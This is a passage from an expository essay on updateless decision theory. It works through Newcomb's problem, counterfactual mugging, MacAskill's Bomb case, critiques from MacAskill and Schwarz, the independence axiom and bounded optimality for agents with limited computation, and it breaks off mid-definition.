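# Updateless decision theory in agents with limited computation

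## Choosing a policy before seeing the evidence

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is the view that an agent should act on the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. A prior is the probabilities the agent assigns to possible worlds before observing anything. The agent keeps to the chosen policy even when it calls for an action that looks bad given what the agent has since observed.

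The theory developed on LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, where Wei Dai (2009) first stated it in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. That post does not yet use the name, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*, and Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* credits Vladimir Nesov as co-inventor. Exact UDT requires calculations that no real machine or brain could finish, so much of the later work is about what finite agents, meaning those with limited memory, time and computing power, should do instead.

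### Expected utility and updating

A utility is a number that measures how much an agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. The examples below measure utility in dollars, so a ticket with a one-in-ten chance of winning $50 is worth $5.

In the standard Bayesian account, an agent starts with a prior and revises it as observations come in. It multiplies the prior probability of each world by the probability of the observation in that world, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. For example, if an urn holds five red and five white balls, the probability that the first ball drawn is red is 5/10. If a red ball is drawn and not replaced, the probability that the next one is red drops to 4/9, and after a second red ball to 3/8. An updateful agent revises its probabilities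 this way, then takes the action with the highest expected utility under the revised probabilities. AlephNeil (2010), in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, calls this procedure "naive decision theory" and presents UDT as the same procedure without the revision step.

An agent that never revises its probabilities sounds like an agent that never learns. That would be a misreading, because a policy can already prescribe a different action for each observation. Write *f* for a policy, *x* for an observation and *o* for an outcome. In an ordinary problem the expected utility of the policy is

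$$EU(f)=\sum_x P(x)\sum_o P(o\mid x,f(x))\,U(o)$$

Each observation *x* contributes one term to the outer sum, and that term depends only on the action the policy prescribes for *x*. The factor *P(x)* scales the term but cannot change which action maximizes it. So the best policy picks, for each *x*, the action with the highest inner sum, which is the same action an updateful agent picks after seeing *x*.

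The two procedures can give different results when something in the world responds to what the agent *would* do on observations other than the one it gets. The probabilities in the formula then depend on the whole of *f*, so the sum no longer splits into separate pieces. Such cases usually involve a predictor, a party in a thought experiment that forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast.

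### Newcomb's problem

The best-known puzzle with a predictor is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophy in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already forecast the agent's choice, and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if the forecast was that the agent would take that box alone. The agent knows all of this.

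Under evidential decision theory, the agent treats its own choice as evidence. It works out the expected utility of each action *a* from the probabilities of outcomes conditional on its taking that action:

$$V(a)=\sum_o P(o\mid a)\,U(o)$$

If the agent takes one box, the predictor has probably foreseen this, and the expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000. If it takes both boxes, the expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. So it takes one box. With these amounts, taking one box has the higher expected payoff whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

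Causal decision theory, by contrast, counts only what an action brings about. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives the formula as

$$U(A)=\sum_K P(K)\,u(A,K)$$

where each *K* is a "dependency hypothesis", a full account of how the things the agent cares about might depend on what it does. In Newcomb's problem two such hypotheses matter, that the opaque box is full and that it is empty. Let *q* be the probability that it is full. Taking one box is worth *q* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth the same plus $1,000. The choice cannot reach back and alter the contents, so *q* is the same number in both sums and two boxes win whatever it is.

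The two sides agree on the payoffs but disagree about what a decision theory should assess. The disagreement is sharpest in a variant where both boxes are transparent. Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that taking both is plainly rational there, since it guarantees $1,000 more. He grants that nearly all the people who irrationally take one box leave with a million dollars, while most of the rational ones leave with $1,000. He thinks the rational people are just unlucky to meet a predictor that rewards irrationality. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose views he is discussing, conclude from the same facts that one-boxing is rational, because they judge a pattern of behaviour by how well the agent who has it fares. UDT belongs on their side, so a reader who agrees with Schwarz will not find much in it to like.

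The transparent variant also shows that an agent can one-box on evidential grounds in the original problem without being updateless. In the original problem, the agent sees nothing informative before it chooses. In the transparent variant, an updateful evidential agent that sees the million conditions on that observation, becomes certain that the two boxes together contain $1,001,000, and takes both.

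Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, use a simpler case to show what the causal calculation leaves out. Two identical deterministic agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma once. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. A causal agent assigns a fixed probability *p* to its twin cooperating, values cooperation at 2*p* and defection at 2*p* + 1, and defects. Its twin does the same, so each gets 1 instead of 2. Neither choice causes the other, but they logically cannot differ, because a deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input. Soares and Fallenstein point out that weaker versions of this link arise whenever others know even partly how an agent decides, such as programmers who can predict its moves with 90% accuracy.

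### UDT 1.0

Dai built his theory on this kind of logical link. He asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, a program *S*. It receives an input *X*, which contains all of its memories and sensory data, and has to return an output *Y*. The world is also a program, *P*, which runs *S* as a subroutine. Returning *Y* rather than another output *Z* therefore changes what happens wherever *P* calls *S* with input *X*. It also changes what happens wherever *P* runs another program that is logically equivalent to *S* or whose output otherwise depends on what *S* returns. A predictor's model of the agent can be such a program.

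Since the agent may not know which program its world is, it works with a list of candidates *P*₁, *P*₂, and so on, and a utility function over the ways they might all run. Dai calls a complete run an execution history; write *E* for a list of histories, one for each candidate. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, puts the rule into exact form. Let *M(X, Y, E)* be the probability that the programs run as *E* describes if the algorithm returns *Y* on input *X*. The algorithm then returns

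$$Y^*=\arg\max_{Y}\sum_{E}M(X,Y,E)\,U(E)$$

An agent using UDT 1.0 considers each output its program could give on the input it has received, and chooses the one with the highest expected utility under the prior. In Newcomb's problem, if the program outputs "one box", there is a 99% chance that the predictor forecast "one box", so the agent takes one box and expects $990,000.

The formula uses the input *X* only to mark which of its own outputs the agent is choosing. The agent never sets the probability of any world to zero because of *X*. Dai explains that if a candidate world never calls *S* with input *X* and does not otherwise depend on the answer, it adds the same amount to the score of every option, so the agent can ignore it. He checks this against the urn. Before each draw, an AI must state the probability that the ball will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability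 it gave to the colour that came up. What it says after one red ball affects the score only in orderings of the balls that begin with red. In 4/9 of these the second ball is also red, so the AI does best to say 4/9, the same answer a Bayesian update would give, though it never performs one.

His other worked example was counterfactual mugging, a puzzle of Nesov's in which a predictor asks the agent for money after a coin toss has gone against it. Here the two methods lead to different choices. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, the theory is meant for cases like this, where causal and evidential agents would both see the value of agreeing in advance to pay but refuse when asked.

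### Two numbered copies, and UDT 1.1

In February 2010 Dai reported a problem that UDT 1.0 gets wrong. Omega, the customary name for a very reliable predictor in these puzzles, has copied the agent and numbered the copies 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own number and chooses option A or option B without communicating with the other. Each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match. Both copies want to maximize the total.

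Under UDT 1.0, the copy that sees "1" has to estimate what follows from *S* returning A on input 1. This doesn't determine what *S* returns on input 2, because a program may treat different inputs differently. So the copy assigns some probability *p* to its counterpart choosing A. Choosing A is then worth 20 × (1 − *p*) in total, and choosing B is worth 20 × *p*. The copy that sees "2" makes the same calculation and has no reason to use a different *p*. Both choose A if *p* is below one half and B if it is above. If *p* is exactly one half, they break the tie the same way because they run the same program. They therefore make the same choice whatever *p* is, and get nothing.

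The copies would win under UDT 1.0 if *M* were designed so that copy 1 is sure copy 2 will choose B, and copy 2 is sure copy 1 will choose A. But the designer would have to solve the problem first and write the solution into *M*, and a decision theory ought to supply that solution itself.

Dai's repair, UDT 1.1, is to choose the entire mapping from inputs to outputs at once. In McAllister's notation *M* now takes a mapping *f* instead of a single input and output, and the algorithm computes

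$$f^*=\arg\max_{f}\sum_{E}M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

before it looks at its input. On receiving *X*, it returns *f\*(X)*. For the two copies there are four mappings. Two of them give both numbers the same letter and are worth $0, while "1 to A, 2 to B" and "1 to B, 2 to A" are worth $20 each. The tie between the last two does no harm. Both copies run the same calculation, so they break the tie in favour of the same mapping, and each then looks up its own number in it.

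UDT 1.0 can also fail in cases without ties or copying. In a case described on LessWrong, an agent sees the result of a coin toss and asks for either $10 or $20. It gets what it asks for only if it would have asked for the same amount had the coin landed the other way, and otherwise gets nothing. Suppose its prior assigns probability *r* to its asking for $10 after the other result. Then asking for $10 has an expected value of 10*r* dollars and asking for $20 has an expected value of 20 × (1 − *r*) dollars, so an agent running UDT 1.0 asks for $10 whenever *r* is above two thirds. It would reason the same way after the other result, so it gets $10 when it could have had $20. An agent running UDT 1.1 compares whole policies and always gets $20.

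*UDT1.01* (2024), the first post in a sequence on making the theory computable, describes the situation as a game among the versions of the agent that see different things. The players all have the same utility function, but they can still settle into an arrangement that none of them can improve by changing its own move alone, even though a joint change would make all of them better off. Dai admitted at the start of his 2010 post on UDT 1.1 that he had assumed choosing each action well would produce the best overall strategy. Later writers who mention UDT without a number nearly always mean the version that chooses whole policies.

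Yudkowsky and Soares developed functional decision theory, which is closely related to updateless decision theory. Both treat a choice as the output of a function that predictors may also be computing. Functional decision theory traces the consequences of a choice through something like a causal graph, whereas Dai prefers to condition on a probability distribution that covers logical facts.

### What the definition takes for granted

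UDT 1.1 fits on one line because *M* and the list of worlds hold much of its complexity. The list of worlds, with their probabilities, is the prior, and the agent must have all of it from the start. Dai suggested that by default it should cover every mathematical structure. *UDT1.01* points out that an "updateless" agent therefore relies on a vast amount of information about its environment, which the problem statement includes without explaining where it came from. The quality of the prior also matters more than it does for an updateful agent, which can discard a world once the evidence rules it out. An updateless agent keeps giving that world its original weight wherever its policy affects what happens there.

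The formula also depends on *M*, which estimates how each world program would run under each policy. A logically omniscient agent would know this exactly, because it would already know every consequence of what it knows, including all mathematical facts. Real agents face logical uncertainty: they are unsure about facts that follow from what they know but that they have not yet computed, such as the thousandth digit of the square root of 7 or what a predictor's program will output. They can resolve this uncertainty only by calculating, not by observing the world more closely. Dai wrote that his agent is not logically omniscient. He gave it a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to estimate the consequences of its choices, called the handling of logical uncertainty an open problem, and labelled his use of expected utility for it a temporary placeholder. McAllister's formal version requires only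 that *M*'s values be non-negative and sum to one, and a very inaccurate *M* could meet these conditions. The formula is guaranteed to find the best policy only if *M* is perfect. It also leaves open whether an agent should ignore the results of its own later calculations as it ignores its later observations, a question that proposals under the name UDT 2 address.

Last, the agent has to know its own program, or at least enough of it to recognise where its output makes a difference in each world. This assumption is hard to reconcile with logical omniscience. An omniscient agent that knows its own deterministic program can work out what it will do, so the statement that it does anything else has probability zero, and probabilities conditional on that statement are undefined. Soares and Fallenstein raise this problem against evidential decision theory, and it also applies to any version of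 UDT that gets *M* by conditioning. The answer given on LessWrong is that the agent must not know its own actions in advance, since the point is to derive them, so it has to remain uncertain about one piece of mathematics while knowing the rest.

Adding a little uncertainty by hand about which action an agent will take can make its decisions worse. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost certain to take a poor action and would take the best one only if cosmic rays struck its hardware. When this agent considers the best action, it conditions on having been struck, concludes that its hardware is damaged, and would pay a significant sum to have itself reset.

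## Policies that look wrong to the agent who must carry them out

The standard example of a policy that requires a visibly losing action is the coin-toss puzzle that Nesov set out in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009).

### Counterfactual mugging

Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid $100 on tails. On tails, it asks for the $100. The agent learns of this only after the coin has landed tails. Omega never lies, and it says that nothing else depends on the agent's answer.

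Under the prior, paying is worth ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950. Refusing is worth nothing, because no money changes hands whichever way the coin lands. So an agent using UDT pays. An updateful agent has already set the probability of heads to zero, so it compares losing $100 with losing nothing and refuses. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* explains the difference by noting that, under UDT, the decision influences both branches. If the coin lands heads, Omega works out whether the agent would pay when asked, and gives it the $10,000 only if it would.

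Nesov rules out the easy reasons for paying, so the agent can pay only because of the way it reasons. The agent will never meet Omega again, so it has no reputation to protect. If there are many quantum worlds, the coin landed the same way in nearly all of them, so no other copy of the agent is collecting the $10,000. The agent also didn't know about the deal in advance, so it couldn't have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it refused.

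Paying can still be the better policy if the predictor is imperfect or the coin is biased. If the coin is fair and Omega predicts correctly with probability *a*, the expected value of paying is −$50 + *a* × $5,000 and that of refusing is (1 − *a*) × $5,000, so paying is better whenever *a* is above 50.5%. If the predictor is perfect and the coin is biased, paying is better whenever the prior probability of heads is above 1/101.

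A commenter under Nesov's post defends paying by imagining that the coin landed heads instead, and that Omega says it would have given the agent $10,000, but the agent would have refused to pay on tails. The agent would then wish it were the sort of agent that pays. Since heads and tails were equally likely, it should want to be that sort of agent, which means paying when asked. Another commenter replies that the results are no longer equally likely, because the coin has landed. Both are right about the probabilities they have in mind, but they disagree about which probabilities should govern the action.

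The same calculation applies when the stakes are higher. In one exchange under the post, Omega would have filled ten Hubble volumes (regions about the size of the observable universe) with whatever humanity would want on reflection if a coin had landed heads. It landed tails, so Omega asks the agent to destroy our own Hubble volume. If utility is proportional to volume, the policy of agreeing is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 1 = 4.5 Hubble volumes. One reader objected that anyone who receives such a request has more likely gone insane than met Omega. The reply, which I think is fair, was to imagine a world where Omega has a long public record of keeping promises like this.

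 It removes the doubt about Omega's honesty, and the agent still has to give up everything around it for a benefit that never arrives.

### Bomb

The philosopher William MacAskill devised a case in which the agent's policy leads to its death. He used it against functional decision theory in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), but it works equally well against UDT. The agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if it takes that box, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that it would take Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note explaining that she had predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, and no one will ever predict its actions again.

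Let *V* be the dollar value the agent puts on not burning to death, and let *ε* be the predictor's error rate, here 10⁻²⁴. Suppose the agent's policy is to take Left even when it sees the bomb. The predictor almost always foresees this and leaves Left empty, so the expected cost is *εV*. If its policy is to take Right on seeing the bomb, it almost always sees one and pays, at an expected cost of (1 − *ε*) × $100. Taking Left is therefore the better policy as long as

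$$V<\frac{100\,(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}\approx 10^{26}$$

An agent that values its life at $10 million takes the bomb, because under the prior this policy costs it a hundred-quadrillionth of a dollar. It pays the $100 only if it values its life at more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. The threshold depends heavily on the error rate:

| Predictor's error rate | Value of life above which the agent pays $100 |
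|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $9,900 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about $10 million |
| 1 in a billion | about $100 billion |
| 1 in a trillion trillion | about $10²⁶ |

A little doubt about the predictor has the same effect as a higher error rate. Suppose the prior includes a one-in-a-million chance that she is a fraud who plants a bomb whatever she predicts. Taking Left then has an expected cost of about *V*/1,000,000, and the threshold for paying the $100 drops from $10²⁶ to about $100 million. If the chance of fraud is one in 10,000, an agent that values its life at $10 million pays. Few people could be confident enough in a stranger to put the chance any lower, which may explain some of the horror at taking Left, although MacAskill's description of the case rules this doubt out.

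The calculation also assumes that the simulated agent saw a bomb. MacAskill's description leaves this open, as a commenter under his post points out. If the simulated agent saw an empty Left box, it took Left, and a bomb can be there only because the predictor made a mistake. The agent's response to seeing a bomb then doesn't affect the forecast. The best policy under UDT is therefore to take Left when the box is empty and Right when it holds a bomb, which matches common sense.

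### Worlds the agent has ruled out

In both cases the agent acts for a payoff in a world it knows it is not in. If that payoff is large enough, it can determine the action even when the world's prior probability is tiny.

Suppose the prior gives world A a probability of 999,999 in a million and world B one in a million. In A, a lamp turns red and the agent may either keep $1,000 or burn it. In B, the lamp can only turn green, and a machine inspects the agent's program and pays $10 billion if the program would burn the money on seeing red. Under the prior, a policy of keeping the money is worth 0.999999 × $1,000, or just under $1,000, and a policy of burning it is worth 0.000001 × $10 billion = $10,000. The agent sees red, is certain it is in A, and burns the money. It would do the same for any payoff in B above about $1 billion.

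More evidence that the lamp is red won't change this, because B keeps its original weight as long as the machine there responds to what the agent would do if it saw red.

Other worlds the agent has ruled out may give it a reason to refuse. A commenter under Nesov's post invented No-mega, who pays $10,000 to agents that would refuse to pay Omega. Let *p* be the prior probability of meeting No-mega, and 1 − *p* that of meeting Omega. Paying Omega is worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950 and refusing is worth *p* × $10,000, so the agent should pay only if *p* is below about 33%. An updateless agent still uses this prior after meeting Omega. One reader thought it obviously wrong to use an old prior when a newer posterior was available, but dropped the objection after noticing that what he would do in a situation can affect worlds where the situation never arises.

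Such worlds cancel out only if the prior balances them very precisely. Suppose a world that rewards burning the money has a prior of two in a million, a world that rewards keeping it has a prior of one in a million, and the prize in each is $10 billion. Burning the money then still has a higher expected value than keeping it, by about $9,000. Capping the utility function is more reliable. If no outcome can be worth more than the equivalent of $500 million, world B can add at most $500 to the value of burning, and the agent keeps its $1,000.

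For an updateless agent, doubling the prior of a world has the same effect on its choices as doubling the utility of everything that happens there. The prior therefore partly expresses how much the agent cares about each world. This can go badly if the agent's goal refers to "the world I am in". Suppose an AI's prior makes it a million times more likely to be on a distant planet than on Earth. If someone on that planet rewards what the AI would do on Earth, the AI may sacrifice Earth even though it can see that it is there. One suggested fix is to let the AI update only on facts that settle what its goal refers to, but it is hard to say how far this updating should go. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the AI could treat the million dollars it sees as a fact about "its" world and take both boxes.

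### Objections and replies

MacAskill's main objection rests on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. An agent that is certain which state the world is in and what each action would bring should take the action with the highest utility. In Bomb the agent has both kinds of certainty, and Right is better than Left, so an agent that takes Left has chosen wrongly.

One objection is that the agent can't be certain, since a careful Bayesian never gives probability one to a claim about the physical world. MacAskill answers that an agent's evidence has probability one for that agent, and that a similar principle for near-certainty would work just as well. The second answer seems enough, because an agent who is 99.9999% sure that Left holds a live bomb would not find it much more attractive than an agent who is certain.

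A more interesting reply is that the situation may never occur. A policy assigns an action to the observation "there is a bomb in Left" whether or not the agent ever makes that observation, just as a function has a value for inputs that nobody gives it. The predictor checks which action the policy assigns. If it is "Left", she plants a bomb only once in a trillion trillion trials, so the scene MacAskill describes almost never happens. On this view, the agent is helping to decide whether the scene happens, so it can't assume the scene is real while deciding.

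Critics answer that an agent who sees a bomb is facing a real bomb. The two sides interpret the problem differently. If the description leaves open whether the scene is real, the defenders' reply works. If it stipulates that the scene is real, the predictor has made her one mistake and an agent that takes Left burns, so defenders of UDT have to say that the agent made an excellent bet and lost.

Another difficulty is that if the predictor's simulation saw a bomb, an agent that sees one can't tell whether it is the simulation or the original. An agent that cares only about itself might take Right, reasoning that the simulation will end in a moment whatever it chooses and that Left will kill the original. UDT as Dai defined it cannot represent this kind of selfishness, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world and does not mark anyone in them as "me". Even a selfish agent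 would have wanted to commit to Left before it looked, but it made no such commitment. The objection is serious for human beings, whose values plausibly include some of this selfishness.

Abram Demski, who has proposed several ways for finite agents to approximate UDT, defends UDT's verdict on Bomb in a comment under MacAskill's post. He holds that anyone posing a decision problem should have in mind a definite way of putting agents into it, which he calls the construction. In Bomb, the construction includes the predictor, her error rate and all the agents for whom she leaves Left empty. UDT does best in the sense that its policy has the highest expected utility under the prior the construction supplies. Demski accepts that this "changes the problem", since MacAskill describes it from the point of view of an agent that has already seen the bomb.

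MacAskill had seen an earlier version of this criterion and thought it absurd. Suppose someone's prior favours avocado sandwiches over hummus, but she has tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. MacAskill argues that if she goes by her prior, she should still order avocado. Demski answers that the prior is used to rank policies, and that in ordinary problems like this one the best policy uses the evidence. If she had a 70% prior chance of preferring avocado, always ordering avocado would get her the better sandwich 70% of the time, while ordering whichever she turned out to prefer would get it every time.

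Wolfgang Schwarz objects to the idea that an agent can choose which situation it is in. He imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. He thinks an agent that refuses because blackmailers mostly leave refusers alone is responding to an option it doesn't have, since it has already been blackmailed. He admits that this is not much of an objection, because neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. He treats the claim that agents who refuse do better as more important. Those who pay do better among agents who already face the blackmailer, but refusers may do better among agents in general because fewer of them are blackmailed. Someone could also punish agents for the theory they use, and then a different theory would do better.

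A symmetric version of counterfactual mugging removes part of this dispute. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and afterwards pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other result. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 either way. An updateful agent treats its answer on the other result as already settled, so it refuses either way and gets nothing. The updateless agent is richer on both results, so the argument for paying doesn't require averaging over a world that didn't happen. Schwarz could still object, as he does about the transparent boxes, that paying loses $100 given what Omega has already predicted.

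The Procreation case involves no predictor. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he believes that his father faced the same choice and decided it by the same theory. If the theory advised against children, he would probably not exist. Suppose that existing is worth 100 to him, that the misery subtracts 30, and that if he refuses, there is a probability *q* that his father refused too. Having children is then worth 70 and refusing is worth 100 × (1 − *q*), so he should have children whenever *q* is above 0.3. He would be accepting a miserable life to secure his existence, even though he already exists. A defender of UDT can question the values or the probability, but UDT does imply this choice if they are correct.

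Schwarz also suggests getting the benefits by changing what a causal agent cares about. An agent with enough pride to prefer ruin to submission refuses to pay blackmailers, and one that cares about its twin as much as itself cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a world like ours, he would rather build an agent with such concerns than change its decision theory. The agent would still take both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem, but he thinks that situation practically never comes up.

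MacAskill has a similar aim but keeps the agent's values as they are. He would assess acts and characters separately, each by its causal consequences. Keeping the $100 can then be the right act even if the best character to have is one that would pay. This explains why an agent that sees heads would wish it were a payer, without implying that paying is right after tails. But the two assessments can conflict, so an agent that follows MacAskill's view may build a successor that it expects to act wrongly.

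MacAskill also disputes the assumption that a forecast depends on the policy. Functional decision theory explains the link by "subjunctive dependence", which holds when two systems compute the same function. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) gives the example of someone who predicts that a calculator will answer 76 to 34 + 42. Both the person and the calculator depend on addition. MacAskill objects that a predictor might instead go by nationality, if Scots tend to take one box and the English two. She would then compute nothing resembling the agent's decision. He also doubts that there is always a fact about which function a system computes. If one calculator prints a minus sign wherever another omits it, whether they compute the same function depends on how we read the sign.

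These are serious problems for a theory that treats shared computation differently from other correlations. Demski replies that the vagueness of functional decision theory was partly deliberate, and that rival theories face similar problems when an agent can prove things about its own program. He thinks UDT is easier to defend in single-player games, where the problem states how each policy affects each outcome. Counterfactual mugging and Bomb are games of this kind if we accept their descriptions, so the doubts about computation don't change the arithmetic, but they do make it harder to say when a real situation has the same structure.

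### Whether choosing policies requires expected utility

All these calculations multiply utilities by prior probabilities and add the results. The usual justification is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about lotteries, which give various outcomes with fixed probabilities. The theorem shows that any agent whose preferences among lotteries satisfy four axioms acts as if it were maximizing expected utility. Stuart Armstrong sets out the axioms in *Expected utility without the independence axiom* (2009). Completeness requires the agent to prefer one of any two lotteries or be indifferent between them. Transitivity requires an agent that prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Continuity requires that if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

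Independence is the axiom in dispute. If an agent prefers A to B, then for any lottery C and any probability *t* above zero,

$$tA+(1-t)C \succ tB+(1-t)C$$

where ≻ means "is preferred to". In other words, mixing the same thing into both options should not reverse a preference. Many people violate this. Someone may prefer a sure $1 million to a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million, and yet prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second pair is just the first pair mixed with an 89% chance of nothing.

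The usual defence is that a trader could exploit such a person. Suppose she holds the 11% chance of $1 million as a draw that gives her nothing 89% of the time and the sure million otherwise. Before the draw, she pays $1 to replace the million with the 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. If the draw doesn't leave her with nothing, she faces the original pair, now prefers the sure million, and pays $1 to switch back, so she has spent $2 to end up where she began. Commenters under Armstrong's post disagree about how much this proves. One insists that people lose no money through inconsistent answers until somebody offers the trades. Another replies that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic describe gamblers in Las Vegas who did lose money this way.

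The trader can exploit her only because she re-evaluates after the draw and ignores the 89% chance of nothing that she has escaped. Peter Hammond showed in 1988 that an agent must satisfy independence if it always carries out its plans and judges each choice only by what is still possible. An updateless agent carries out its plans but does not judge choices that way. It can choose the 10-in-11 chance before the draw and keep to that choice afterwards, even when offered a sure million, so the trader gets no second dollar. Critics of this strategy, known as resolute choice, object that the agent acts against its own preferences at the moment of choosing. UDT's answer in Bomb faces the same objection, so someone who accepts that answer can hardly object to resolute choice on these grounds.

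Scott Garrabrant drew a stronger conclusion in 2022, in an answer to the LessWrong question *why the focus on expected utility maximisers*. He regards the concept of expected utility maximization as a theoretical mistake, beyond the claim that humans lack utility functions. Every argument for utility that he knows of assumes that an agent, on making an observation, stops caring about the worlds where the observation went differently. He holds that reflectively stable agents, those that would not want to change how they decide, keep caring about those worlds. The updateful agent in counterfactual mugging is not reflectively stable, because before the toss it would have chosen to turn itself into an agent that pays.

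If Garrabrant is right about the arguments, UDT has lost a justification but is still consistent. An agent can still assign utilities to histories and rank its policies by expected utility, as Dai's formula requires. It would then satisfy independence when comparing policies, even if its individual actions seemed to violate it. But we would lack a reason why it must satisfy independence. An updateless agent with a fixed prior makes only one choice, among the lotteries that its policies produce. Any ranking of those lotteries that has a best member can guide that choice, and there is no later choice for it to contradict.

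A parent with one car to give and two children might be indifferent about which child gets it and still prefer to toss a coin. The independence axiom rules out that preference, because it requires a mixture of two equally good outcomes to be exactly as good as either. The standard answer is to describe the outcomes more fully, so that "the daughter gets the car after a fair toss" differs from "the daughter simply gets the car". This makes the preference consistent with the axiom, but the same method can make almost any pattern of choice consistent with it, which leaves the axiom giving little guidance. Such doubts are older than UDT. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* covers alternatives to expected utility that their proponents put forward as standards of rationality, as well as those meant only to describe what people do.

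Armstrong shows that an agent can give up the independence axiom and still come close to maximizing expected utility. He takes a utility function as given and replaces independence with two weaker conditions. First, the agent never prefers a risky lottery to a guaranteed amount equal to its mean. Second, the agent values a lottery at almost its mean if its standard deviation is small enough relative to that mean. More exactly, for every *ε* > 0 there is a *δ* > 0 such that the agent prefers any lottery with mean *μ* > 0 and standard deviation below *δμ* to a guaranteed amount of (1 − *ε*)*μ*.

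Suppose it will meet *n* independent lotteries, each with mean *β* > 0 and standard deviation at most *K*. Accepting them all gives a total with mean *nβ* and standard deviation at most *K*√*n*. The ratio of spread to mean is then at most

$$\frac{K\sqrt n}{n\beta}=\frac{K}{\beta\sqrt n}$$

which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. For large enough *n*, the agent therefore prefers the whole bundle to a sure (1 − *ε*)*nβ*. If it refused more than a fraction *ε* of the lotteries, the rest would have a mean below that amount and would be worth no more than their mean. So it must accept nearly all of them, as an expected-utility maximizer would.

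For example, a cautious agent might turn down a bet that wins $1.50 or loses $1 with equal probability, because the standard deviation of $1.25 is five times the mean of $0.25. A hundred such bets have a mean of $25 and a standard deviation of $12.50, and lose money overall less than 2% of the time. With 10,000 bets, the standard deviation is only 5% of the mean.

The argument suits an agent that chooses policies, because such an agent already evaluates all its bets together. But it gives much less support to the strange verdicts above. Burning the money in the lamp case is a bet with a mean of $10,000 and a standard deviation of about $10 million, so the agent would need about 400 million independent bets like it to bring the standard deviation of their average down to 5% of the mean. An agent that doesn't accept the independence axiom could keep its $1,000 without violating either of Armstrong's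 conditions.

Independence between the bets matters just as much. If all 10,000 of the small bets depend on the same coin toss, their total has a mean of $2,500 and a standard deviation of $12,500, still five times the mean. An updateful agent no longer faces this risk once it has seen the coin land, but an updateless agent still counts both results. Any basic uncertainty in its prior about what kind of world it inhabits correlates its bets in the same way, however many it makes.

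## The best decision rule for an agent with limited memory and computation

UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy at once, and the number of policies grows very fast with the number of observations. An agent that makes ten yes-or-no observations can receive 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different inputs. If it has two actions, it can assign either one to each input, so it must compare 2¹⁰²⁴ policies, or about 10³⁰⁸. A computer that checked a trillion trillion policies every second would need more than 10²⁷⁶ years, even if it already knew the expected utility of each one.

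The search is this large only when the value of an action on one input depends on what the policy prescribes for the others. In an ordinary problem, the agent can treat each input separately, which takes 2,048 calculations. An updateful agent needs only two, for the input it has received. UDT was invented for problems where the inputs do depend on each other in this way. Many of these take less computation than the worst case, because the predictor responds to what the policy prescribes for only one input, and the agent can still treat the other 1,023 separately.

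### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian argue in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that running the ideal rule for as long as time allows is a poor starting point. They call a program calculatively rational if it eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it began. A chess program of this kind picks the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. If it has to stop early, it may do worse than a cruder program designed for the time available.

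Russell and Subramanian therefore compare programs instead of actions. Let *M* be a machine, *L* the set of programs it can run, and *p(E)* the probability of environment *E*. Write *V(l, M, E)* for the utility of what happens when *M* runs program *l* in *E*. A program is bounded-optimal if it is

$$l^*=\arg\max_{l\in L}\sum_E p(E)\,V(l,M,E)$$

The environment keeps changing while the program runs, so *V* already includes any loss from computing for too long. For a chess computer with 8 megabytes of memory, *L* contains 2 to the power 2²⁶ programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of these programs has the best expected score under tournament rules, but nobody knows which.

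The best program is easy to find in a smaller example. An agent has three procedures for choosing an action, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and whose choices are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. A deadline arrives at a random moment in the next ten seconds, and the agent then acts on the best procedure it has finished. The 7-second procedure has a 30% chance of finishing, so running it alone is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running the 5-second procedure alone is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one is also worth 0.25. No other sequence does better, so the agent should leave its most accurate procedure unused.

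Proving that a program is exactly optimal is much harder when the set of programs is large, so Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker property. A program *l* is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants *k* and *n*₀ such that

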